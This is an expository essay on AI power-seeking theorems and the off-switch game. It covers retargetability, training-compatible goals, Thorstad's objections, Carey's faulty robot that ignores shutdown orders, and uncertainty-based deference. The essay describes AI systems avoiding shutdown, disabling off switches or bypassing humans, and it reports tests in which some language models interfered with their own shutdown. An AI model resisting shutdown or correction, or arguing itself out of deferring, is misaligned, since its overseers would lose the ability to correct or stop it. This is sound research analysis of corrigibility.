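Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality and kept the counting argument. They describe any process that produces behaviour as a function f that takes a parameter θ and returns the probability that the agent ends up in a given set of outcomes. The parameter could be a utility function that an agent consults or a reward function that engineers use in training. Here θ is a setting that someone chooses, whereas in the previous formula it stood for the numbers inside the network. The orbit of θ contains all its permuted versions, as in the 2021 paper.

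Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The process is retargetable from A to B by n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ if the following holds for every θ in the orbit that makes A more likely than B:

- Each permutation turns θ into a parameter that makes B more likely than A.
- Each of these new parameters belongs to the set of parameters under consideration.
- The new parameters are all different, including those that come from different starting parameters.

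The theorem is that every orbit then contains at least n times as many parameters that favour B as that favour A. The proof is by counting, because each parameter that favours A has n partners of its own that favour B.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a Pac-Man game that ends when the ghost kills Pac-Man or he reaches a cherry or an apple. Let A contain death and B contain the two fruits. Suppose the agent values the endings at 10, 5 and 0 in some order and chooses each with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Economists and psychologists often use this rule, known as Boltzmann rationality, to model people who usually but not always choose what they like best.

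| Value of death, cherry, apple | Chance that Pac-Man survives |
|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0.7% |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0.7% |
| 5, 10, 0 | 99.3% |
| 5, 0, 10 | 99.3% |
| 0, 10, 5 | over 99.9% |
| 0, 5, 10 | over 99.9% |

Death is more likely than survival in the top two rows. Swapping the value of death with that of the cherry or the apple in these rows produces each of the other four rows exactly once, and survival is more likely in all four. The rule is therefore retargetable by two permutations, and twice as many orderings favour survival as favour death.

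The same holds for a satisficer, an agent that picks at random among all the options it considers good enough. If it accepts anything worth at least 3, two of the three endings qualify. In the two orderings where death is worth 0, it always survives. In the other four, death is one of the two acceptable endings, so it survives half the time. Two orderings therefore favour survival, none favours death, and four are ties. Turner and Tadepalli state in their caption that two-thirds of the orderings strictly favour survival for every rule they tabulate, but their own figures for the satisficer contradict this. The theorem still holds, because the number of orderings that favour survival (two) is at least twice the number that favour death (zero).

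Turner and Tadepalli prove the general result for every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options, including a rule that seeks the worst outcome. Averaged over all six orderings, such a rule must choose each ending equally often, because only the values distinguish the endings. Two of the three endings require survival, so each of these agents survives two times in three on average, as it would by choosing an ending at random. The tendency to survive comes from the list of endings and from giving every ordering the same weight. An agent can have this tendency without any particular skill at pursuing goals, although it must be able to reach the ending it selects.

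### What the parameter has to control

That ability matters a great deal for trained systems. Turner and Tadepalli use the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player can at first move in four directions or jump. A simple learning procedure tries these five actions, records the reward for each and settles on the one with the highest estimate. The number of ways to assign the rewards that lead it to favour one of the other four actions is at least four times the number that lead it to favour climbing down the ladder.

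Now suppose the player will die unless it climbs down at once. The count of actions is the same, so the procedure tends to choose an action that leads to death. It tends to keep the player alive only if the parameter controls where the player ends up much later, because the player must be alive to reach most of those later situations. Turner and Tadepalli compare the two cases to turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a randomly chosen destination.

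Whether a training process has this kind of control depends on how well it explores. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room of the game. No choice of rewards for the items in the temple can make it leave, so it is not retargetable towards the other rooms. Turner and Tadepalli then imagine a better algorithm that can explore three more rooms. The first room contains a key and one of the others a sword. If training produces a player that stays in the first room because the key is worth more, training with the two rewards swapped produces one that leaves to get the sword.

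This argument assumes that the trained player goes for whichever item is worth more. Training therefore has to make behaviour follow the reward in this environment, though it need not produce an optimal policy for every reward function. From such cases, Turner and Tadepalli suggest that more capable algorithms will be more retargetable and that advanced reinforcement learning will, for most reward functions, produce agents that seek power. They label this as speculation, and it also assumes that different rewards instil different internal goals.

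The theorem also does not determine which parameter the engineers will use. It weights all members of every orbit equally, whereas a company chooses and tests the reward it uses to train its system. Turner and Tadepalli list cases in which their results give no cause for concern: the agent's aims match human interests, its decisions are not retargetable, or they are retargetable only over immediate actions. Turner has also noted that an agent trained to imitate people is not retargetable by a utility function, because its training favours whatever people did. Large language models are first trained at length to predict human text, so the theorem is mainly relevant to their later reinforcement learning, and only as far as that training can redirect what the model does.

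### Which goals fit the training?

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), DeepMind researchers Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to include training in the theorem itself. Many goals can fit the same training rewards, because those rewards leave open the value of states that the agent never visited. The goals that fit all the rewards form the training-compatible goal set. The researchers assume that the agent learns a random goal from this set and then enters a new situation where it can either shut down or continue, and they prove that it is likely to avoid shutdown.

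The argument again swaps rewards, but only between states whose value the training has left open, because any other swap would contradict the training. Suppose a perfectly patient robot can shut down or settle in any one of ten rooms that it never saw in training, and the rewards for these rooms are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1. If the reward for shutdown is another such draw, shutdown is best one time in eleven. If training has fixed it at 0.9, shutdown is best about 35% of the time, and at 0.99 about 90% of the time. Training that includes shutdown can therefore change the result, but even a high reward for shutdown may be lower than the reward for one of many unknown alternatives.

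This approach accepts Turner's point that the goal can differ from the training reward. In a well-known example from another study, an agent learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it in an environment with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Collecting keys and opening chests had gone together during training.

But Krakovna and Kramár still assume that the trained agent has a goal that a reward function can represent and that it pursues this goal optimally. They also assume that every compatible goal is equally likely, although training methods make some ways of generalising more likely than others. If simple goals are likelier than complicated ones, or familiar human goals are likelier than strange ones, counting the compatible goals is not enough to calculate the probability that the agent avoids shutdown. The calculation also requires knowing how likely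 the training method is to produce each goal.

### From useful to catastrophic

Suppose that trained agents did tend to keep their options open. That would still leave a long way to go to the conclusion that they are likely to take power from humanity. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

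- **Goal Realization:** certain things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

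In stating the thesis, Bostrom moves from a claim about what is useful to agents to a claim about what they will pursue. Thorstad objects that an agent with several goals often declines to do something useful. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Far fewer people would want to rule the world than to rob a bank. An argument that AI will disempower humanity has to show that AI systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and Thorstad raises five challenges to the idea that the theorems show this.

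He calls one of them premise shifting. At most, the theorems support the claim that an agent will resist being switched off. This helps answer someone who says we could switch off an agent that was trying to disempower us, but it gives no reason to think an agent would try. POWER doesn't provide that reason either, because it measures how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, whatever they are, and an agent could seek POWER to benefit humanity. This objection is sound, but it applies mostly to people who cite the theorems as evidence for catastrophe, since Turner and colleagues called the step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources from others a conjecture.

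The wise fool problem is less convincing. Thorstad complains that the theorems model agents as clever enough to defeat humanity but simple enough to be described by reinforcement learning, which psychologists have long found inadequate for human thought. But the theorems use reinforcement learning's formalism without assuming anything about how the agent thinks. They apply even to an agent that reasons at length about morality, if it ends up choosing the option it ranks highest and the environment meets their conditions. Its reasoning does affect which rankings are likely, and that brings back the problem of weighting.

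The theorems are designer-neutral, meaning that they assume almost nothing about the people who build the agent, but we want to know what happens when designers use their judgment. Thorstad considers two ways to understand a claim about most permutations of an agent's rewards. If it describes how a particular agent behaves, it is irrelevant, because the agent acts on its own rewards and not on permuted ones. If it describes how the agent could have turned out, it assumes that a slight change in design or training could easily have scrambled the rewards, which the theorems do not support.

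Thorstad makes the same point with an example in his challenge about amorality. Someone can help an old lady across the street, or insult, mug or murder her. If we assign the person's values for the four actions at random, helping ranks highest in only a quarter of the arrangements. No one concludes that a moderately decent person will probably harm her. Likewise, Thorstad argues, the number of ways to disempower humanity is no reason to expect an agent with some moral understanding and motivation to do so.

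### Counting sheep

The remaining challenge, threat durability, is that an engineer might remove the danger with a trivial change. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it can do only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything available elsewhere, so the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it.

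In the example environment from the 2021 paper, the agent could settle in Off or in three other places. If Off is replaced by a Dreamland with 30 states, and all the rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, a perfectly patient agent goes to Dreamland about 91% of the time. When Off was a single state, the agent went there less than 25% of the time.

Defenders of the theorems then face a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, engineers can solve the problem by adding it. If they reply that a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them similarly, they stop treating every permutation equally, and can no longer conclude that agents avoid shutdown because it is only one state among many.

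Thorstad prefers the second reply, and so would most people, since few would expect a machine to choose confinement because the engineer had divided it into 30 varieties. Like Ofer's action log, the example changes the count by adding distinctions that no one cares about. It doesn't show that real agents will accept shutdown, and relying on Dreamland for safety would be the same mistake as relying on the original count to prove danger.

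*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, June 2026) reduces the five challenges to three. Thorstad keeps premise shifting and threat durability, no longer lists the wise fool problem, and moves much of the material on designers and morality into a new challenge, the motivational inertness of involution. An involution is a relabelling that only swaps pairs of states, the kind the theorems use. Thorstad grants that most permutations of a shutdown-seeking agent's values would make it avoid shutdown, but he denies that the agent was therefore lucky to have the values it has. He argues that training that works reasonably well would not easily have produced the permuted values, just as he could not easily have come to prefer robbing old ladies to helping them.

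The 2026 paper also addresses the informal argument that training will go wrong. Thorstad accepts that engineers will sometimes reward the wrong thing, that goals will sometimes extend badly to new situations, and that some of these errors will escape detection. But he finds no known example nearly severe enough to support the claim about catastrophe, and notes that many of the examples involve very simple systems. He also reports asking GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave moral reasons, which he takes as evidence that language models understand what people want. This conversational reply is fair evidence of understanding, but weak evidence of what a system would do when acting over a long period with goals of its own.

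### Which aims do converge?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the thesis differently, using decision theory to see which aims still appear when very little is assumed about an agent's desires. According to Thorstad, acquiring resources does not appear, and only three aims do: preserving options, preserving the agent's current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance.

The bias against chance can even favour shutdown, as in the earlier example of an agent choosing between certain shutdown and two gambles.

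A preference for keeping options open need not lead to conflict with humans either. Gallow suggests that disempowering humanity might close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. He also distinguishes preserving options from making them as secure as possible, since an agent might keep a choice available without using large resources to guard it against every threat.

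Christian Tarsney concluded in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but that it may not help much with prediction, because we often cannot rank an agent's options by power until we know something about its goals. He thought the claim was more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An option that gives an agent control over almost everything will be best for many more goals than an option that gives some advantages and removes others. Similarly, the bounds in the power-seeking theorems become stronger as one set of outcomes grows relative to the other.

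### A default that designers must overcome

Turner defends the counting argument as a claim about what to expect under ignorance. If we know only that an agent's behaviour depends on the value of outcomes, and most outcomes require it to gain power first, we should expect it to gain power. Avoiding this conclusion requires more information about the agent's objective. In Turner's contrived example, a green pixel appears whenever the agent has sought power, and the designers are known to have chosen a utility function that is zero whenever the pixel is visible. Real designers would need something equivalent, such as evidence that their training reliably produces goals that do not favour taking control.

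An experiment in computer chess lends the default some support. Researchers gave a chess program a random number for every position instead of a sensible evaluation, and versions that searched further ahead still beat versions that searched less. A program that looks for the highest of many random numbers tends to choose moves that lead to many positions, and having many available moves is an advantage in chess. But trained networks do not always search through outcomes as this program did, and their designers try hard to avoid assigning values at random.

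Thorstad accepts a modest version of the default claim. In 2024 he wrote that results which ignore designers' judgment show, at most, that designers should use some. The disagreement is over how much judgment designers need. If training can go wrong in many ways and only careful work prevents it, the default claim is a serious warning, but if ordinary training on human text and feedback already excludes most harmful goals, the claim describes agents that nobody is likely to build. The theorems cannot settle which is true, because that depends on how training selects goals, which their proofs leave out.

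Tests of trained models give more direct evidence. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that some language models interfered with their own shutdown in a test environment, and that how often they did so depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. The results show that some trained systems can act against being switched off without anyone intending it, so ordinary training does not reliably prevent such behaviour. But because the wording mattered so much, some of the interference could be a failure to follow unclear or conflicting instructions rather than a sign of a general wish to survive. Tests of a few models, each the product of its own training, also cannot show what most rewards would produce.

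Researchers would have to train the same kind of system many times, swapping the rewards between outcomes, to test retargetability itself. Turner suggested doing this in simulated worlds such as the building game *Minecraft*. Suppose each run rewards the agent for reaching a different patch of land within a million blocks. Weak agents would wander around their starting point whatever the reward. Competent agents would usually have to travel far, so for most rewards they should learn to find fast transport. If the theory is right about trained agents, such common habits should become stronger as training improves. If the agents' behaviour does not change to match the swapped rewards, retargetability cannot be the source of any power-seeking they show.

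## Does uncertainty about human wishes make a machine accept being switched off?

The power-seeking theorems assume an agent with a fixed goal, and such a goal often gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell notes in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues looked for an agent without this reason. Their machine aims to satisfy a person's preferences but isn't sure what they are, so her reaching for the switch is evidence that it was about to do something she doesn't want.

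### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a human and a robot, and one proposed action, such as booking a hotel room for her. U is how much better the action would be for her than doing nothing, and it can be negative. She knows U well enough to act on it but can't write her preferences down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over U. The robot's payoff is her utility, so the players have the same goal and differ only in what they know.

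The robot moves first and has three choices. "Act" covers every way of bypassing the human, including disabling the switch.

| Robot's choice | Payoff if she would allow the action | Payoff if she would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | U | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U to her. The robot's incentive to defer is the expected value of deferring minus the value of the better alternative:

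Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

If Δ is positive, the robot defers. If it is negative, the robot acts when E[U] is positive and switches itself off when E[U] is negative.

Uncertainty can make Δ positive in the game only because the human's decision depends on U. If lightning triggered the switch instead, and the action went ahead with probability p whatever its value, deferring would be worth p · E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0. In general, an agent that can't learn more about its reward function behaves as if the average reward function were the true one.

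### Why deferring to a rational human never costs anything

Theorem 1 concerns a rational human, who allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. The proof has three steps:

1. She lets good actions through and stops bad ones, so deferring yields the larger of U and 0, whatever U is.
2. The larger of U and 0 is at least U, and it is at least 0.
3. Averaging preserves both inequalities, so deferring is worth at least E[U] and at least 0. Hence Δ ≥ 0.

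Deferring beats acting by the average loss that the human prevents, and it beats shutdown by the average gain from the actions that she allows. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts. If the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, both amounts are positive, so the robot strictly prefers to defer. The whole result depends on the first step, which assumes that the human is rational.

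*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. He considers every utility between −40 and 60 equally likely, so booking without asking has an expected utility of 10. If he asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the average utility when she does is 30, so asking has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking adds 8 because it lets Alice reject the booking when its utility is negative, which has a 40% chance and would mean an average utility of −20.

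Rob gains less by asking if he is more confident that Alice will like the hotel. If he considers utilities between −10 and 90 equally likely, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. He still prefers to ask, but only by half a unit.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. I. J. Good proved a version of it in 1967 for a person who maximises expected utility, receives free information before choosing, and is certain to update her beliefs by the rules of probability. Whatever she learns, she can still choose the option that looked best beforehand, so her best option given what she now knows is at least as good as that one. Averaged over everything she might learn, choosing after learning is therefore at least as good as choosing now.

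In the hotel example, Alice's answer tells Rob whether U is positive, and once he knew that, he would make the same choice she does. Neth points out that deferring is not quite the same as learning the answer, because Rob also gives up the final decision. This makes no difference as long as Alice's answers are always right.

### When the human makes mistakes

Corollary 1 covers a robot that is certain of U, the value of the action to the human. If U is positive, the robot gets U by acting and π(U) · U by deferring, which is less unless she is sure to allow the action. If U is negative, the robot gets 0 by switching itself off and less by deferring, unless she is sure to stop the action. A robot that is certain of her preferences therefore does worse by deferring unless she is rational, in which case it is indifferent. The formula printed in the proof sketch swaps the cases of positive and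 negative U and, taken literally, would make deferring optimal however erratic she was. The corollary still holds, because the definition of Δ gives the correct formula.

Bypassing the human is sometimes desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler could not judge whether something was wrong, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The robot in the game has no preference for human control as such. It defers to the human when it expects her decision to serve her better than its own, and otherwise bypasses her.

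Between the rational adult and the toddler, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues place a noisily rational human, who errs mostly when little is at stake. She allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone she is. As β approaches 0 she becomes rational, and as it grows she approaches a coin toss. With β = 10, Alice would approve a hotel worth −10 to her about 27% of the time, and one worth −40 about 2% of the time. Applied to the two versions of the hotel example, the formula gives:

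| Rob's belief about U | Book at once | Ask a rational Alice | Ask Alice with β = 10 | Asking is better if β is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 16.5 | about 43 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 39.5 | about 6.6 |

When Rob is unsure, he asks Alice even if she is very unreliable. With β = 43, she would approve even the worst possible hotel more than a quarter of the time. When he is fairly confident, modest noise in her answers makes him book without asking.

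Theorem 2 expresses the same trade-off as a formula for the case in which the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

π′(U) is the slope of π, which shows how much more likely she is to allow an action as it gets better for her, and C is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The last term is what the robot would expect to lose if her overrides were random, and the first is what it gains because they are not. If she decides by tossing a coin, the slope is zero and she overrides half the time, so Δ = −|μ|/2 however uncertain the robot is. If μ is 0, the last term is zero, and deferring to a noisily rational human is optimal at any β.

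### Five numbers for any kind of irrationality?

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, objected that normal distributions and this model of noise are usually unrealistic. They claimed to handle any belief about U and any kind of irrationality with five numbers:

- p, the probability that the action is good for her
- g, its average benefit if it is good
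- l, its average cost if it is bad
- r₊, the probability that she judges correctly when it is good
- r₋, the probability that she judges correctly when it is bad

The value of deferring is then p · r₊ · g − (1 − p)(1 − r₋) · l. In the original hotel example, p = 0.6, g = 30 and l = 20. If Alice errs one time in five, whether the hotel is good or bad, deferring is worth 14.4 − 1.6 = 12.8, which is still more than booking at once. Rob should stop deferring only if she errs more than about 31% of the time. More generally, a robot that would otherwise act should bypass the human if the benefits she would wrongly block outweigh the harms she would rightly prevent.

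This formula comes from the paper's proof. The printed theorem has r₋ where the proof has 1 − r₋, and the corollary that follows is also misprinted. Read literally, the corollary implies that bypassing the human is never better than deferring to her, even if she is always wrong.

Correcting the misprints leaves a more serious problem. The formula multiplies the average benefit by the average reliability of Alice's judgment, which is valid only if her reliability is unrelated to how good or bad the action is. Suppose she always judges correctly when the hotel is worth at least 20 or costs her at least 20, and always wrongly when less is at stake. She is then right about two-thirds of the good hotels and half of the bad ones, so the formula values asking at 12 − 4 = 8, and Rob books at once because booking is worth 10. But the hotels she rightly approves are worth 20 to 60. They make up 40%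 of the possibilities and average 40, which adds 16. Those she wrongly approves make up 20% and average −10, which subtracts 2. Asking is therefore worth 14, more than booking at once.

The proof by Wängberg and colleagues mistakenly omits a condition that the result needs. The noisily rational human violates this condition, because she errs mostly when little is at stake. Their result is a good approximation for a person whose mistakes are unrelated to the stakes, but it does not cover every kind of irrationality.

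### Learning her tastes before deciding

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, raised other objections to that model. It represents an erring human as someone who tries to minimise her own utility, which they found counterintuitive. This representation is harmless, because with only two options, choosing wrongly is the same as choosing the worse one. They also objected that the robot never learns anyone's preferences. This is a real gap, since Russell's proposal depends on machines learning from human behaviour.

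In their version, the human first sends the robot a message that consists of past choices, such as which of two risotto recipes she preferred. The robot uses these choices to estimate how much she would like a new recipe and her best existing one. It then makes the new recipe, keeps to the old one, or lets her decide. Her choices are boundedly rational, meaning that random noise affects how she compares options. She nearly always gets an obvious comparison right, but does little better than chance on a close one. Their main proposition has four cases:

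| | Robot certain of her tastes | Robot uncertain of her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Rational human | Deferring is never worse than the alternatives | Deferring is always optimal |
| Boundedly rational human | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on how uncertain the robot is and how noisy she is |

The left-hand column agrees with Corollary 1. If the robot is certain which recipe is better, deferring to a noisy human sometimes leads to the worse one, so on average deferring does worse than choosing the better recipe itself, unless the two are equally good. So if the human is noisy, deferring can be optimal only when the robot is uncertain, and even then it may not be.

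Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had assumed that asking the human doesn't lower her utility. Benavoli and colleagues also proved what happens when it does. A robot that is certain of her tastes then never defers, even if she is rational, because her answer can't improve its choice. An uncertain robot defers to a rational human only if the expected gain is at least as large as the loss from asking. In the hotel example, if each question lowers Alice's utility by one unit, Rob still asks when he is unsure, because the expected gain is 8, but books without asking when he is confident, because the expected gain is only 0.5.

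Benavoli and colleagues then simulated 1,000 humans with randomly generated tastes, each of whom sent the robot 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only a single best estimate of the human's tastes never deferred. Three robots that tracked their uncertainty in different ways all deferred in some cases and behaved similarly. Benavoli and colleagues concluded that designers should avoid learning methods that give no measure of uncertainty. The simulation illustrates the proposition, but it is not independent evidence about real assistants, because the robots were programmed to follow the decision rule that the proposition describes.

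Another version of the game allows for people who sometimes can't say which of two options they prefer. The human compares options without error if their utilities differ by more than a threshold, and otherwise names both. If the robot defers and she names both, its payoff is the pair of utilities, each minus a penalty for her indecision. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the robot is certain of her tastes. If a new recipe is worth 5 more than the old one, she can't tell them apart, so the robot does better by making the new one itself. If it is worth 30 more, she chooses it, and deferring is exactly as good as acting.

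Benavoli and colleagues summarise this case by saying that a robot facing a boundedly rational human must be uncertain if it is to leave its off switch alone. Their own proposition is weaker, because a robot that is certain can also defer without loss whenever the options differ enough for the human to tell them apart. If the robot is uncertain, whether it defers depends on how it compares a pair of payoffs with a single one. A cautious rule requires the worse payoff in the pair to be at least as good as acting or doing nothing, while a permissive rule requires this only of the better payoff.

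Benavoli and colleagues also consider a human who has several utilities, such as taste and health. If one option is better on every utility, the earlier results still hold. If each option is better on some utility, the robot cannot rank them and remains undecided. The researchers expect that having more utilities to estimate would make the robot more uncertain, and so make it defer more often, but they don't prove this.

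### What the paper claimed and what others cited it for

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stated many of the limits themselves. They called the game an abstract model, comparable to the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves out deception, coercion, repeated interaction and groups of humans or machines. They described their noisily rational human as a very simple kind of imperfection. In the game, the human is the robot's only source of information about U. With other sources, they wrote, the robot might have a reason to disable the switch, learn about U elsewhere, and then decide for itself. They left the effects of a wrong model of the human to future work.

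They also warned against making a machine as uncertain as possible. They modelled a designer who sells robots to a population of customers. Each robot receives a noisy estimate of what its customer wants, and the designer can make it treat that estimate as less reliable than it is. This strengthens the robot's incentive to defer, but on average the robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches what the evidence justifies. The loss from exaggerating the uncertainty grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose among.

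In his essay, Russell cites the game as "at least one case of a provably beneficial system". He defines this to mean that the human's expected reward is higher with the robot than without it, whatever her actual reward function is. For a rational human, the claim is nearly right. If the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, it defers, and she receives the larger of U and 0. She is better off than without the robot when U is positive and no worse off otherwise, even if the robot's probabilities are badly wrong.

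But the guarantee that the robot helps Alice whatever her tastes are depends on her never approving a bad action, so it fails if she is only noisily rational. If β = 10 and the hotel is worth −10 to her, she approves it 27% of the time and loses about 2.7 on average by having an assistant that asks. Rob may still be right to expect that asking will benefit her, because he averages over all the tastes she might have.

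In the essay, Russell writes that such proofs are possible "at least in simple cases" and under assumptions that are "reasonable (if not strictly true)", and he describes humans as irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed. Shorter statements of the result omit these conditions. Slides from a talk by Russell (2019) list as theorems that the robot has a positive incentive to let people switch it off and that it is provably beneficial. In a later lecture, Russell described deferring, asking permission and accepting shutdown as features of the optimal solutions to such games, but this is true of only some of these games and not of the one with the toddler. An article on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI, described the paper as being about ensuring that an AI's off switch is "always accessible", although in the paper's own example the car is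 right to keep the switch out of the child's reach.

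## What happens to that result when the machine's picture of the human is wrong?

Theorem 1 depends on a rational human and on the robot's beliefs about her. The robot must consider her real preferences possible, receive her answer correctly, and know nothing relevant that she doesn't. Its uncertainty about her preferences must last until she reaches for the switch. It must also already aim to satisfy those preferences, and getting a machine to do that is a difficult open problem, according to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which proposes a way to make agents accept changes to their goals, whatever those goals are.

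### A sign error that no evidence can correct

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examined robots whose model of human preferences contains a programming mistake. The off-switch game comes from the framework of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a machine tries to maximise a human's reward and infers that reward from her behaviour. A system is corrigible if it lets the people in charge correct it or shut it down.

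In Carey's first game, the robot chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The value of the risky action depends on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and which only the human knows. She recommends an action, and a correctly coded robot follows her recommendation because it reveals θ. But one robot in ten has a plus sign in its code where there should be a minus.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
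|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, real value (2 − 52θ) | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, value in the faulty code (2 + 52θ) | 2 | 54 |

In the faulty code, the risky action is better than the safe one for either value of θ, so the faulty robot takes it whatever the human recommends. As a result, she loses 50 in 5% of games, which lowers her average by 2.5. She can never earn more than 2, so her average is negative whatever she does. With her best instructions she averages about −1.05, and the game would be worth playing only if fewer than about 6% of robots had the fault.

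Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot has started on the risky path. The faulty robot calculates that continuing is worth 2 or 54, so it carries on. It is as uncertain about θ as a working robot, but this doesn't help, because the mistake affects both of the possibilities it considers. The robot is certain that the action is good for her and expects her to choose at random up to 1% of the time, so it treats the order as one of those random choices.

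The earlier theorems don't cover this robot because they assume it has the correct probabilities for the human's reward, given what it has observed. Carey points out that a wrong prior (the probabilities the robot starts with) would cause the same trouble. Such errors are realistic, because no machine can reason about all possible worlds and all possible values. Engineers have to use approximations, and the theorems apply only if these are free of bugs and suit every future situation in which the machine's values might go wrong, but a shutdown button is meant to work when other precautions have failed.

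Smitha Milli and colleagues had proposed a partial remedy. Their robot obeys the human for a trial period while checking how well its model predicts her choices. If the predictions are poor, it defers to her from then on. Carey describes a faulty robot that would pass this test. The human always picks the better of two actions, but the robot's software treats the two as a single action, so it predicts her perfectly during the trial. When the robot later decides for itself, it performs the worse action every time. If the better action is shutting down, the robot ignores all her orders to shut down after the trial.

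Engineers could instead hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders. A human who recommends the safe action and then orders a shutdown if the robot takes the risky path gets 1 from each working robot and 0 from each faulty one, an average of 0.9. However, the faulty robot will avoid the point where she can order a shutdown if another route leads to the risky payoff, because its model of her includes occasional mistaken shutdown orders. Rewarding the robot heavily for shutting down doesn't solve this, because working robots then shut down too and nobody gains anything.

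Carey proposes a small, simple module that watches for shutdown commands and can override the rest of the system. Ideally, engineers could verify its code rigorously. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the system's reward function or prior is wrong. Carey thinks such a system could be described within the CIRL framework but does not construct one. The module looks feasible, but verifying it would not establish that the rest of the system has the right incentives, and Carey's own examples show how hard those incentives are to control when the other code is faulty.

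### Does the machine want the answer?

Deferring resembles gathering free information, the subject of Good's 1967 theorem. For an agent that will learn exactly one of several mutually exclusive facts E, the theorem states that

Σ p(E) · max E[f | E] ≥ max E[f]

where p(E) is the probability of learning E and each maximum is over the agent's options f. The left side is the average value of the best option after learning, and the right side is the value of the best option now.

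"Free" means that learning changes neither the agent's options nor its utilities. Neth notes that asking Alice about the hotel might change what she wants, and that Rob could have an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy. The theorem also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update by conditionalization (replacing each probability with the probability given what it has learned). Neth gives three reasons why an AI system might not meet these conditions.

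In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, risk-sensitive agents may give extra weight to bad outcomes. A simple version starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of its probability. Suppose Rob thinks there is a 90% chance that Alice would like the hotel, which would be worth 20 to her, and a 10% chance that she would dislike it, which would be worth −10. Her answers are wrong one time in ten, and Rob makes the final decision.

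- Booking at once is worth −10 + 0.9² × 30 = 14.3.
- After a "no", the chance that she would like the hotel falls to 50%, and booking is worth −10 + 0.5² × 30 = −2.5, so Rob would give up the booking. After a "yes" he would book.
- Asking therefore leads to 20 with probability 81%, to 0 with probability 18% and to −10 with probability 1%. It is worth −10 + 0.99² × 10 + 0.81² × 20, or about 12.9.

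Rob prefers not to ask, because he gives extra weight to the risk of being misled by the answer. An expected-utility maximiser would book even after a "no", because booking would still be worth 5 on average, so asking would not make it worse off.

Other agents have imprecise beliefs, represented by a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, showed that Good's theorem does not extend to such agents under plausible decision theories. Suppose Rob puts the chance that Alice would like the hotel at exactly 70%, and she would gain 10 if she liked it and lose 10 if she didn't. Booking is then worth 4. Alice hums half the time, and Rob has no idea how her humming relates to whether she would like the hotel. After a hum, the chance could be anything from 40% to 100%, and the same is true after silence. If Rob judges an option by the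 worst case in the range, booking is now worth −2, so he will not book whatever he hears. Before listening, he would therefore prefer not to find out whether she is humming.

The third reason is computational. Conditionalization is NP-hard, and so is approximating it, so nobody knows an efficient general method for either. Real agents will therefore sometimes update wrongly, and a sufficiently advanced one would know this about itself. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* argues that agents who are uncertain about how they will update can be rationally required to reject free and relevant information. Even a tiny probability of updating wrongly is enough to create some situation where this happens.

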